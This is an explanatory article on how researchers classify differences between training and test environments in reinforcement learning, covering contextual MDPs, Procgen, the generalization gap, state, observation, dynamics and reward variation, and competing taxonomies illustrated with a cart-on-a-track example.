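# Classifying the differences between training and test environments in reinforcement learning

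## Training and test environments in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a real one. Researchers train it in some environments and may then test it in others, which can differ in many ways. For example, a robot may encounter a floor more slippery than any in its simulator, or a game-playing agent may face a level it has never played. A drop in score after such a change is hard to interpret without knowing what differs, so researchers have sorted the differences into kinds. The main classification comes from Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

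### Agents and the parts of an environment

At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and gives the agent a numerical reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game up to the loss of the last life. The return is the total reward of the episode. Many algorithms train on a discounted return, which multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1, so that later rewards count for less. In either case, the goal is to learn a policy with the highest possible expected return.

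The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $(S, A, R, T, p)$ of states, actions, reward function, transition function and starting-state distribution. Often the agent cannot see the full state, so the model also needs a set of possible observations $O$ and an observation function $\phi$. CoinRun, a simple platform game, illustrates each of these parts. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as part of Procgen, a suite of 16 games that measures how well agents cope with new levels.

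| Part | What it is | In CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| States $S$ | The situations the environment can be in | Level layout; positions of the character, obstacles and coin |
| Actions $A$ | The moves open to the agent | 15 discrete inputs, the same in every Procgen game |
| Transition function $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ | The probability of each next state, given the present state and action | The rules of movement and collision, with no randomness |
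| Reward function $R$ | The number the agent receives | A fixed positive amount for reaching the coin |
| Observation function $\phi$ | What the agent perceives of a state | A color image of 64 by 64 pixels |
| Starting-state distribution $p(s_0)$ | How likely each first state of an episode is | A generated level, with the character at the far left and the coin at the far right |

### Scores from the training environment

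For years, researchers trained and tested agents in the same environment. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, still called this customary for the most common benchmarks. An agent tested this way can score highly through memorization alone. But if an agent will spend its whole existence in one environment and keep learning there, its score in that environment is what matters. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, recommended reporting performance during training for roughly this reason.

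Machado and colleagues showed an extreme case of an algorithm relying on a deterministic environment. In the Atari 2600 emulator they studied, a game always began in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always led to the same outcome. They tested an algorithm called the Brute, which records the histories it has tried and replays the best one so far, with an occasional random action to find a better one. It beat DQN, a well-known deep-learning agent, in two of five games, scoring 6,909 against 3,501 in Asterix and 1,432 against 673 in Space Invaders. They then introduced "sticky actions", under which the emulator ignores the agent's new choice with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous action. The Brute's scores fell to 308 and 148, while DQN's stayed close to their earlier values, at 3,123 and 687.

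Sticky actions expose an agent that replays a fixed sequence, but they are much less effective against a neural network that has memorized a set of levels. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) found this in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using small mazes in which the best possible return was always 2.1. They generated each maze from a numbered random seed and used separate pools of seeds for training and testing. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes. On the easiest type of maze, the best agents with convolutional networks (a design suited to images) reached 2.1 in training in all four cases. On unseen mazes, they averaged −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1, respectively.

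In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes, with probability one half, so that nothing an agent learned about objects there could help it elsewhere. With 10 training mazes, the agents still scored 2.1 in training, which only memorization could explain, but about −0.6 on test mazes. When the researchers added sticky actions and random starting positions to the training mazes, the overfitted agents kept their high scores, because these changes only move an agent into states close to those it already knows. Testing on a separate set of mazes did reveal the overfitting. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports the same pattern. Agents trained on one level of a game called Zelda scored close to the maximum on that level but often did worse than a random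 policy on other levels.

### Contexts

To separate training from testing one needs a way to speak of many related environments at once. Kirk and colleagues use the contextual Markov decision process, which Hallak and colleagues introduced in 2015, in a version from 2021 by Ghosh and colleagues. A context is the seed, label or list of parameter values that fixes one particular environment. The full definition is a tuple

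$$\mathcal{M} = \big(S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s' \mid c), p(c)\big).$$

Here $C$ is the set of possible contexts and $p(c)$ is the probability of drawing each one. $S'$ is the set of underlying states, which describe everything about the situation except the context, and $p(s' \mid c)$ is the distribution of starting states in context $c$. The full state is the pair $(s', c)$. Since the reward, transition and observation functions all take the full state as input, a change of context can alter any of them, and it can also alter the starting states. Only the set of actions is the same in every context.

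In a contextual MDP, the transition function must give probability zero to any step from $(s', c)$ to a state with a context other than $c$, so the context can change only between episodes. In Procgen, each game is one contextual MDP whose context is the level seed, and fixing the seed leaves an ordinary environment with a single level.

Kirk and colleagues reserve the word "context" for variation that the experimenter sets. They exclude the seed behind the random numbers that many simulators draw while an episode runs, because nobody controls the randomness of the real world. Treating that seed as a context would, in principle, make every random environment a collection of deterministic ones. Under their definition, contexts can be visible to the agent or hidden from it. A Procgen agent receives only the image, so it sees the effects of the level seed but not the seed itself.

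Later work has kept this vocabulary. *Before We Adapt* (2026) describes a context as long-term properties of the environment that stay fixed during an episode, and reports that most work on generalization without further training uses the contextual model. Some papers define the split with probability distributions instead of sets. For example, *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) defines separate distributions over contexts for training and evaluation. The two forms are interchangeable for most purposes, but only distributions can describe a test that changes just how often familiar contexts occur.

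### The zero-shot objective and the Procgen split

Given a contextual MDP, an experimenter picks a training set of contexts $C_{\text{train}}$ and a test set $C_{\text{test}}$, both subsets of $C$. Restricting the model to a subset $C'$ means discarding every other context and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one:

$$p'(c) = \frac{p(c)}{\sum_{k \in C'} p(k)} \quad \text{for } c \in C', \qquad p'(c) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

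Kirk and colleagues write the result as $\mathcal{M}|_{C'}$. Let $\mathcal{M}_c$ be the single environment that a context $c$ fixes, and $\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)$ the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in it. The expected return in the whole contextual MDP is the average of these values, with each context weighted by its probability: $\mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}) = \sum_{c \in C} \mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)\, p(c)$. The zero-shot problem is then to produce a policy that maximizes

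$$J(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}),$$

using only a fixed budget of steps and episodes in $\mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}$. During training the learner may be free to choose which training contexts to practice more often, as long as it never draws one from outside the training set.

"Zero-shot" means that the agent is evaluated in the test contexts without first training in them. Transfer learning and meta-reinforcement learning, by contrast, typically allow the agent several episodes to adjust to a new context, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. The Sonic Benchmark (2018) is not zero-shot because, although it separates training levels from test levels, it permits a million steps of practice at test time. A zero-shot agent can still adapt within an episode. Kirk and colleagues define the policy as a function of the whole history of observations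 and actions, so an agent with memory may work out that the floor is slippery and walk differently from then on.

Procgen's protocol is an example of these definitions. On the easy setting, the agent trains on 200 level seeds with a budget of 25 million steps and no limit on the number of episodes, and the researcher then measures its return on the full distribution of levels. $C_{\text{train}}$ is thus a set of 200 seeds, each with probability 1/200, and $C_{\text{test}}$ is the set of all seeds. The hard setting uses 500 levels and 200 million steps. The test set formally contains the training set, which the definitions allow. The overlap is harmless because the training levels are such a small share of all levels. In the earlier CoinRun experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, for example, there were $2^{32}$ possible seeds, so 200 levels are about one in 21 million.

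Cobbe and colleagues used the Procgen suite to examine the limits of scoring agents on the levels they trained on, as was common in earlier work. They trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, much as in an Atari game, with each agent moving to the next level after a success and starting over after a failure. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels, which looked like progress. But when the researchers randomized the order of the levels at test time, the agents' performance showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

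### The generalization gap

The usual measure of how much an agent loses on the way from training to test is the generalization gap, the mean return in the training contexts minus the mean return in the test contexts:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}) - \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}).$$

For the convolutional maze agents above, the gap is 2.1 − (−0.1) = 2.2 after training on 10 mazes and 0.1 after training on 1,000. When the training and test contexts are identical, the gap is zero by construction, whatever the agent has memorized, which is how the older practice hid the problem. Testing on separate levels reveals a large gap. On Procgen's hard setting, Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000 and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap.

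A small gap between training and test return does not show that an agent plays well. A policy that ignores the screen and presses one of Procgen's 15 inputs at random learns nothing from the training levels, so its expected return in a level depends only on that level. The 200 training levels are a random sample from the test distribution, so its mean return on them matches its mean over all levels, apart from sampling error. Its gap is therefore about zero, even though it plays very badly. Similarly, in some Procgen games, trained agents had a small gap only because they scored poorly on both training and test levels.

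The gap between training and test return can also mislead when training and test contexts come from different distributions. If the test contexts are harder, even a random policy shows a positive gap without having overfitted, and if they are easier, its gap is negative. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test return as the main measure. They suggest using the gap as a supplement, either to choose between algorithms with similar test returns or when a user cares more about a predictable score after deployment than the highest one. The second use assumes that a small gap on the benchmark carries over to a new setting, and measuring the gap does not show this.

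### What the survey covers, and the two questions behind the classifications

Kirk and colleagues first posted their survey as a preprint in November 2021, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in January 2023. It covers only the zero-shot setting, which excludes methods that collect data from the test environments, and only problems with a single learning agent. Kirk and colleagues concede that one could treat other players as part of the transition function, but researchers who study new opponents or teammates use rather different methods. The survey focuses on empirical work rather than theory. It also distinguishes its topic from an older sense of "generalization", in which an agent copes with unfamiliar states within a single environment.

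Kirk and colleagues' survey starts by treating zero-shot generalization as a class of problems. They doubt that anyone can improve generalization in general, because a method that helps with one kind of difference between training and test environments may hurt with another. The contextual MDP makes no assumption about what the training and test contexts have in common, so it does not by itself distinguish these problems. That requires a classification, and the existing ones are based on two questions.

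Two questions help classify how training and test environments differ. The first is what changed: the states in which episodes start, how the agent perceives them, the dynamics, or the rewards. The second is whether the test contexts have values inside the training range, combine familiar values in a new way, or have values outside the range. The questions are independent, since friction and background color can each take a test value inside or outside the training range. For Procgen, the first question can be partly answered, because the generator decides each level's layout, artwork and object placement. The second can hardly be answered, because a seed is an arbitrary number and seed 201 is no further from the training levels than seed 4,000,000.

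## Variation in states, observations, dynamics and rewards

Kirk and colleagues label each environment by which of four functions vary across its contexts: the distribution of starting states $p$, the observation function $\phi$, the transition function $T$ and the reward function $R$. An environment has state variation if $p(s \mid c_1)$ and $p(s \mid c_2)$ differ for some contexts $c_1$ and $c_2$, where $s$ is the underlying state. The definitions of observation, dynamics and reward variation are the same, with $\phi$, $T$ or $R$ in place of $p$. One environment can have several labels.

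The labels describe the full set of contexts, but a given test may use only some of them. If friction differs between contexts but the experimenter picks only contexts with the same friction, that test involves no dynamics variation. New level layouts count as state variation because the layout is part of the underlying initial state.

### A cart on a track

A simple environment shows how the four kinds of variation differ. A cart runs on a straight track 20 meters long, with a red cross at 5 meters and a blue cross at 15 meters. Ten times a second, the agent receives a camera image of the whole track and the cart's speed and direction, and it pushes the cart left, pushes it right or does nothing. In the standard version, the track is gray, the cart starts at rest in the left half, and a push accelerates it at 1 meter per second squared. The agent earns one point for each step in which the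 cart stands still on the blue cross, and an episode lasts one minute.

The agent should therefore reach the blue cross and stop there as fast as possible. A cart with speed $v$ that can slow down at rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. Apart from small rounding effects, the best policy is to push toward the cross until the remaining distance equals $v^2/2a$, then push the other way. The table shows what happens when one function changes and the others stay the same.

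| Kind | Function that depends on $c$ | Change to the cart | Best action in a given state | What reveals the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State variation | $p(s \mid c)$ | It starts near the right end | Same | One observation |
| Observation variation | $\phi(s, c)$ | The track is green | Same | One observation |
| Dynamics variation | $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, c, a_t)$ | A heavy load cuts the effect of a push to 0.4 | Can differ | Two observations and the action between them |
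| Reward variation | $R(s, c)$ | Only the red cross earns points | Can differ | No observation, only the reward itself |

The fourth column matters because of a condition that *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) proposes for benchmarks. The paper argues that a single policy should be optimal in every training and test environment. Otherwise, even a perfect learner must do worse in some environments than the best policy for that environment.

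### State variation

Starting the cart at 18 meters does not change the effect of a push or what earns points. In a Markov decision process, the best action depends on the current state and what can happen from there, not on how the episode began. A policy that is optimal from every state of the standard version is therefore optimal here too, and the first image and speed reading contain everything it needs.

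However, a trained agent may have almost no experience of these states. In training it approached the blue cross from the left, so it rarely had to drive left toward the cross. Its training scores therefore depend very little on what its network does at 18 meters. State variation requires a policy to act well in unfamiliar situations.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) showed in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that generalization can be hard even when the agent sees the full state. They built a game in which the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. Since the picture determines the label, the optimal policy guesses correctly on the first try. They trained DQN on a limited set of pictures. On new pictures, it sometimes guessed wrong and then repeated the same guess at every step. Two variants with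 the same training score did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a mistake, and the other tried the labels in order of confidence.

Ghosh and colleagues explain this through the agent's uncertainty. A limited set of training contexts is compatible with many environments, and the agent cannot tell which one it will face. They prove that the best policy for the test maximizes expected return over these environments, weighted by their probability given the training data. Such a policy may hedge in ways that would be suboptimal in training. In their example, a robot must find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map, which always works in the zoos it trained in, or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. If map reading works in fewer than 95% of new zoos, looking through the windows is the better strategy there, but ordinary training will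 favor the map.

### Observation variation

Painting the track green does not change the cart, the crosses or the points, so the best action in each underlying state stays the same. The agent can see the new color in the first image, but the policy needs to ignore the change. This is difficult if the color, or anything else in the image, happened to correlate with success during training.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the situation with the formula

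$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the context. The function $f$ produces the features that are the same in every context, such as the character and its enemies. The function $g_\theta$ produces the features that change, such as background textures, and $h$ combines the two into what the agent sees. The aim is a policy that responds only to $f(s)$.

Song and colleagues found a policy that failed to do this in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. They trained agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others. Maps of the pixels that most affected the agent's choices highlighted the on-screen timer, which goes up as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the training target of 5,000 points. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the mean test score rose from 1,052 to 1,141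 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs.

Since Sonic's levels also differ in layout, Song and colleagues built a case in which only the observations change. The agent receives the state in two encodings, one fixed and one scrambled differently in each level. Suppose the best action is $Ps$ for some matrix $P$. After training on one level, a policy can compute a share $k$ of this action from the fixed encoding and the remaining $1-k$ from the scrambled one. Every value of $k$ gives the same actions in that level, and so the same training score, but only $k=1$ works in a new level. For a one-step version of the task, the researchers proved that standard gradient descent does not remove the part computed from the scrambled encoding. In experiments on the full task, a larger scrambled encoding widened the generalization gap, and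 adding layers narrowed it.

An agent should ignore a change in its observations only when the change affects irrelevant features. Suppose the cart's speedometer reads 25% too high. The best action at each true speed stays the same, but the best response to a given reading changes. When the true speed is 2, the speedometer shows 2.5, and a policy that treats this as the true speed will brake too early. The agent cannot detect the fault from one reading, but with memory it could compare the reading with how far the cart moved between two images. It has to correct its observations, which is closer to what it must do when the dynamics vary.

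### Dynamics variation

A heavy load increases the distance the cart needs to stop. Suppose the cart is 4 meters from the blue cross and moving toward it at 2 meters per second. Without the load, it needs 2 meters to stop, so the agent should keep pushing forward. With the load, it needs 5 meters, so the agent should already be braking. The image and speed reading are the same in both cases, but the correct actions are opposite.

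A policy without memory has to treat them the same way. If it follows the rule for the unloaded cart, a loaded cart that starts 10 meters from the cross will overshoot by about 4.3 meters. If it follows the rule for the loaded cart, it will never overshoot, but an unloaded cart will take 8.4 seconds to arrive instead of 6.3. Irpan and Song make the same point about MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator whose observations often consist of the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. When gravity or friction varies, a policy that sees only the current observation cannot be optimal at every value, because a single speed measurement does not reveal acceleration. They note that a policy can still maximize its average return across all values. This may be enough for someone who wants robustness, but the policy need not be optimal in any particular environment.

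An agent with memory can do much better. If it pushes the cart from rest for a tenth of a second, the speed will be 0.1 without the load and 0.04 with it, so one step is enough to identify the load. This test wastes no time when the cart starts far from the cross, because pushing toward the cross is the best first action in either case. When the dynamics vary, a policy must therefore infer a hidden parameter from experience and adjust to it, unless the experimenter provides the parameter as an input. Irpan and Song mention work in which a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, learned to encode the physical parameters in its internal state without being given them.

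*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) models only variation in dynamics, which depend on a hidden parameter, while the reward stays the same. Because the parameter is constant during a task, the agent has to estimate one fixed quantity, which is simpler than tracking a hidden state that changes. The agent may not need a precise estimate. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) distinguishes the information needed to identify a context from the information needed to act almost optimally in it, and identifying the context can take more. The cart's agent, for example, does not need to know the load until it has to brake.

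### Reward variation

If only the red cross earns points, the best action for a cart at rest in the middle of the track changes from pushing right to pushing left. Both versions produce the same images and speed readings, so remembering past observations does not help the agent tell them apart. Even if the agent receives its rewards as an input, they are zero in both versions until the cart stops on a cross. A cart that starts in the middle needs about 4.5 seconds to reach the right cross directly, but 10.8 seconds if it tries the wrong one first.

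*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which an agent crosses an empty grid. When the goal moves from the agent's right to its left, the rewards for its actions switch, but each action still moves the agent the same way. When rewards vary, a policy usually needs the goal as an input, for instance as a target position or a written instruction. But some reward changes are harmless, such as doubling every reward, which does not change the best action in any state.

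### The cost of building each kind

Kirk and colleagues consider state and observation variation the easiest to engineer. It is generally simpler to change how a simulator draws a scene or arranges its objects than to design a physics engine with adjustable parameters. Generating levels from random seeds makes both kinds of variation easier still, and is often the only good way to get a large variety of states. For reward variation, the designer must also decide how to specify the goal so that a single policy can be optimal in every context.

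These are the survey's judgments rather than measurements of development time, and how hard it is to vary the dynamics depends on the simulator. In a program as small as the cart, each of the four changes takes about one line of code. Benjamins and colleagues extended existing environments, including ones built on the physics engine Brax, so that researchers can set properties such as friction, gravity and mass. Varying the dynamics is hardest when the engine does not expose the quantity a researcher wants to change.

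Reward variation is difficult for a different reason. One line of code can move the points to the red cross, but the benchmark is flawed unless the agent has a way to know about the change. Zhang and colleagues deliberately built mazes with this flaw by flipping the signs of rewards at random. Kirk and colleagues add that when states or observations vary, it is usually easier to check, at least intuitively, that one policy can be optimal in every environment.

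### Robots, patients and vehicles

Real applications usually combine several kinds of variation. Kirk and colleagues give three examples. The first is sim-to-real transfer, in which a robot's policy is trained in a simulator and then run on a physical robot. They treat the simulator and reality as one contextual MDP, with some contexts simulated and others real. The context generally affects the starting states, observations and dynamics, but they expect the reward to stay the same.

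*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) includes a reward gap, which can arise in two ways. The simulated task may leave out part of the real objective, or the other mismatches may affect the reward indirectly. Only the first is reward variation in the sense defined above, because the second leaves the reward function unchanged.

In sim-to-real transfer, the experimenter knows the simulator's context, such as its friction, and could give it to the policy, but on the real robot this information is normally unavailable. Many researchers therefore use domain randomization, which varies the simulator's parameters during training in the hope that their range covers the real values. Some also train a second model to infer the context so that the policy can adjust to it.

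In medical treatment, each patient is a context. Patients respond differently to the same treatment, which is dynamics variation, and they may also provide different measurements, which Kirk and colleagues count as state variation. Medical records can reveal part of the context. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, applied this approach to a simulated drug treatment for prostate cancer. Their model tracks the number of drug-sensitive cells, $x$, and drug-resistant cells, $y$, with the resistant cells growing according to

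$$\frac{dy}{dt} = r\,y\left(1 - \frac{\alpha x + y}{\kappa}\right).$$

Here $r$ is a growth rate, $\kappa$ is the largest number of cells that the tumor can sustain, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly the sensitive cells hold back the resistant ones. Two patients with identical tumors but different values of $\alpha$ will respond differently to the same month of treatment.

An earlier study fitted this model to 32 real patients and gave all of them the same $\alpha$ and growth rates, so only their initial cell numbers differed. This is pure state variation, but a doctor cannot see it in one observation, because the monthly blood test measures only PSA, a marker that tracks the overall size of the tumor, and not the number of cells of each type. One observation is enough for the cart only because it reveals the full state. Xie and colleagues therefore let the policy use the whole history of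 PSA measurements and treatments. They also let $\alpha$ and the growth rates vary, which adds dynamics variation.

In the simulator, the learned policy kept the cancer from progressing for 50.35 months on average, compared with 29.58 months under an existing rule that pauses the drug when PSA has halved and resumes it when PSA returns to its original level. When PSA measurements had random errors of up to about 20%, a policy trained on exact values lost much of its benefit, while one trained with such errors kept nearly all of it. These results depend on how well the simulator describes real tumors.

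Learning from hospital records creates a further problem, because doctors may act on information they do not write down. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) simulates patients whose frailty is known to the doctor but missing from the data. Frail patients receive aggressive treatment more often and respond to it less well, so a model that averages the records mixes the effect of the treatment with that of frailty.

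Self-driving involves all four kinds of variation. The vehicle is given a destination, which determines the reward. A new city changes the starting states, weather and time of day change what the cameras record, and the road surface changes how the vehicle responds. A vehicle may train in only some cities or weather conditions and still have to drive well in others.

A single factor can also change several functions at once. Snow, for example, alters the camera image and makes the road slippery. A policy that has learned to ignore the road's appearance would lose its earliest warning that it needs to brake sooner.

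## Rival classifications and changes they place differently

Other researchers have drawn up their own classifications, which can label the same change differently. For example, Kirk and colleagues classify a new background color as observation variation, while *A Unified Causal-Origin Taxonomy of Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a change in the starting state. Both labels are valid because the definitions let researchers choose which quantities count as part of the state.

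### Three other lists of sources

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divided a robot's environment into sensors, motors and physics. They write one step in version $d$ of the environment as

$$o_t \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f(s_t;\theta^f_d),\,\sigma^o_d\big), \quad u_t \sim \mathcal{N}\big(g(a_t;\theta^g_d),\,\sigma^u_d\big), \quad s_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(h(s_t,u_t;\theta^h_d),\,\sigma^s_d\big).$$

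Here $\mathcal{N}(m,\sigma)$ is a random draw centered on $m$ with spread $\sigma$. The function $f$ produces the observation, $g$ turns the agent's command $a_t$ into the force $u_t$ that the motors deliver, and $h$ produces the next state. The starting state has the same form. Environments can therefore differ in four places, in each case through a systematic shift ($\theta$) or the amount of noise ($\sigma$). A different camera shifts $f$, a worn motor shifts $g$, a heavier object shifts $h$, and changing wind adds noise to $h$. The reward function does not depend on $d$, so this scheme omits reward variation.

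Kirk and colleagues group changes to motors and physics together as dynamics. Their table of environments lists the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues under dynamics and observation variation. In the cart example, the agent cannot use its data to distinguish a motor change from a physics change, because a worn motor that delivers 40% of its force moves the cart exactly as the heavy load did. The distinction matters mainly to an engineer who must decide whether to replace the motor. Even for the engineer the distinction is slight, because Zhao and colleagues count a changed friction constant as physics but extra friction in the robot's joints as part of the motors' response.

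Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues (2021) wrote *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* with safety engineering in mind. They worry that a trained agent returns an action in every situation, even one unlike any in its training. Their example is a driverless vehicle that must cross a warehouse without collisions. They list seven hazards absent during training: workers, other robots, a changed layout, multiple goals, an unusual starting position, vehicle malfunctions and noisy sensors. They trace each hazard to one or two elements of the Markov decision process, namely the set of states, the set of actions, the transition function, the reward function and the starting-state distribution.

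This list includes the set of actions, which Kirk and colleagues hold fixed across contexts. It has no observation function, so a noisy sensor must go under one of the other elements. For example, if the cart's speedometer reads 25% too high, that reading is the speed in the state. One push from rest then changes this speed by 0.125 instead of 0.1, so the sensor fault counts as a change in dynamics.

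Haider and colleagues also sort states by their relation to the agent's experience. They distinguish the states an agent has explored, all the states it could encounter during training, and the states it can reach after deployment. A cart at rest at 18 meters may be new to an agent even though the agent could have reached that state in training. This division depends on the agent as well as the environment, because two agents with the same training contexts can explore different parts of them.

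### Five factors of a single step

Wibowo and colleagues take their method from supervised learning, where a model learns to predict a label $y$ from an input $x$. Researchers there factor the data distribution as $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ and ask which factor differs between training and test. If only the inputs differ, they speak of covariate shift. If the relation between inputs and labels differs, they speak of concept drift. Wibowo and colleagues factor one step of reinforcement learning in the same way:

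$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s,o)\; p(s' \mid s,a)\; p(r \mid s,a,s').$$

A distributional shift occurs when the joint distribution differs before and after some point in time. At least one of its factors must then differ too, and each factor that differs is a source of the shift. The five possible sources are the starting state, the observation mechanism, the policy implementation, the transition dynamics and the reward mechanism.

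If $p(s)$ means the distribution of states that the agent encounters at any moment, as one version of the paper describes it, then almost every change in dynamics also changes $p(s)$. A slippery floor, for example, takes the agent to different places. Another version avoids this problem by using the distribution of the initial state, $p(s_0)$. It treats differences in the states an agent visits, or in its return, as effects of a shift and not sources of one.

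The policy factor has no counterpart in the other classifications. Wibowo and colleagues use it for cases where a policy's learned parameters stay the same but the hardware or software that runs it changes. Their main example is quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision so that a policy can run on a small embedded computer. Suppose an agent values two actions at 1.10 and 1.20 and picks the higher. If the new hardware rounds values to the nearest 0.5, both become 1.0, and an agent that breaks ties by taking the first action on its list may now choose differently, even though the environment and the observations have not changed.

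A worked example in one version of the paper does not establish this effect, because its result comes from mismatched scales and not from rounding. In the example, an agent scores each of two actions by multiplying an input by a weight and adding an offset. At full precision the scores are about −0.124 and −0.389, so the agent picks the first action. Wibowo and colleagues then multiply each input, weight and offset by 127, round it to an integer and get scores of −0.258 and 0.067, which reverses the choice. However, the product of two numbers scaled by 127 has a scale of 127², and they add an offset with a scale of only 127, so the offset almost disappears. With the offset at the correct scale, the scores are −0.123 and −0.390, and the agent still picks the first action. A mismatch like this in a robot's software would still be a change in policy implementation.

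The two versions also differ in how broadly they define the policy factor. One counts any change in the policy, including those from ordinary learning. Under that definition, every training run contains a continuous distributional shift, and the category does little to describe how test conditions differ from training. The narrower definition, which counts only changes in implementation while the parameters stay fixed, is more useful.

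| Classification | Where a change can occur | No separate category for |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Starting states, observations, dynamics, rewards | The set of actions; the policy's implementation |
| Zhao and colleagues | Starting states, observations, motors, physics; each by a systematic shift or by noise | Rewards |
| Haider and colleagues | Set of states, set of actions, dynamics, rewards, starting states | Observations |
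| Wibowo and colleagues | Starting states, observations, policy implementation, dynamics, rewards | The set of actions |

### When the change happens

Wibowo and colleagues separate the source of a change from its timing. They call the setting out-of-distribution generalization if the change falls between training and evaluation and the agent's parameters then stay fixed, and non-stationary adaptation if the change happens while the agent is still learning. One experiment can include both. For example, Shakerimov, Alizadeh and Varol (2023) trained policies in simulation and tested them on a real rotary pendulum with an extra weight that the simulator did not model, first without further training and then after additional training on the real device. The extra weight is a change in dynamics in both tests.

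Kirk and colleagues define the zero-shot setting differently. The RL² algorithm trains a recurrent network on 5-by-5 mazes, and the network is then tested on unseen mazes, some of them 9 by 9. The agent gets several episodes in each new maze, and the network's memory carries what it learned from one episode to the next. Wibowo and colleagues classify this as out-of-distribution generalization because the parameters stay fixed. Under Kirk and colleagues' definition, the same test is not zero-shot because the agent adapts over several episodes. "No training at test time" can therefore mean either that the parameters stay fixed or that the agent does not adapt across episodes.

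### How every difference can become a change in starting states

Kirk and colleagues' definition of a contextual MDP has a consequence that they do not draw. Since the full state is the pair $(s', c)$, the starting distribution is

$$p\big((s',c)\big) = p(c)\,p(s' \mid c).$$

Restricting the contextual MDP to a training set or a test set changes only the context probabilities $p(c)$. The transition, reward and observation functions take the full state as input, so they are the same in both restricted models. Only the probability of starting an episode in each full state differs. If the context counts as part of the state, every difference between training and test is a difference in starting states, and none belongs to the other three kinds of variation.

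The heavy load makes this concrete. Let the state of the cart be its position $x$, its speed $v$ and a number $k$, which is 1 for an empty cart and 0.4 for a loaded one. If $a$ is −1, 0 or 1 for a push to the left, no push or a push to the right, then one step changes the speed according to

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.1\,k_t\,a_t, \qquad k_{t+1} = k_t.$$

This rule holds for both carts. In training, the cart always starts in a state with $k=1$, and in the test it starts in a state with $k=0.4$. The change that the previous section classified as dynamics variation is now state variation, although the cart moves exactly as before. The green track can also be reclassified as state variation if the observation function takes the track's color from the state, and so can the switch to the red cross if the reward function takes the rewarded color from the state.

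Whether a change affects the starting state or the dynamics can depend on how the state is defined. Wibowo and colleagues built a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles, in which an agent walks to a goal. If the state includes the obstacles' coordinates, the transition function moves the agent one cell unless an obstacle in the state blocks it, so moving the obstacles before the episode changes only the starting state. If the state is just the agent's position, the transition function must encode which cells are blocked, and moving the obstacles changes the dynamics.

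Moving the obstacles can correctly be described as a change in either the transition dynamics or the initial state, and the paper has used both descriptions. One version uses relocated obstacles and a relocated goal as its example of a shift in transition dynamics. Another classifies published studies with new maze layouts, or with relocated holes and unsafe cells, as changes in the initial state. In that version's own experiment on dynamics, the obstacles move one cell at every step. This is a clearer case of changed dynamics, but one could still describe it as a change in the initial state by including the obstacles' speed in the state.

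A quantity that stays constant during an episode can be part of the underlying state or only of the context. If it is in the state, its variation is state variation; otherwise, the label depends on which function uses it. Kirk and colleagues do not specify which constant quantities belong in the state and which only in the context. In practice, their labels follow the way programmers divide up a simulator. The arrangement of objects counts as state, the drawing code as observation, the physical parameters as dynamics, and the task as reward. This convention helps people who build or modify benchmarks because it shows which part of the program to change.

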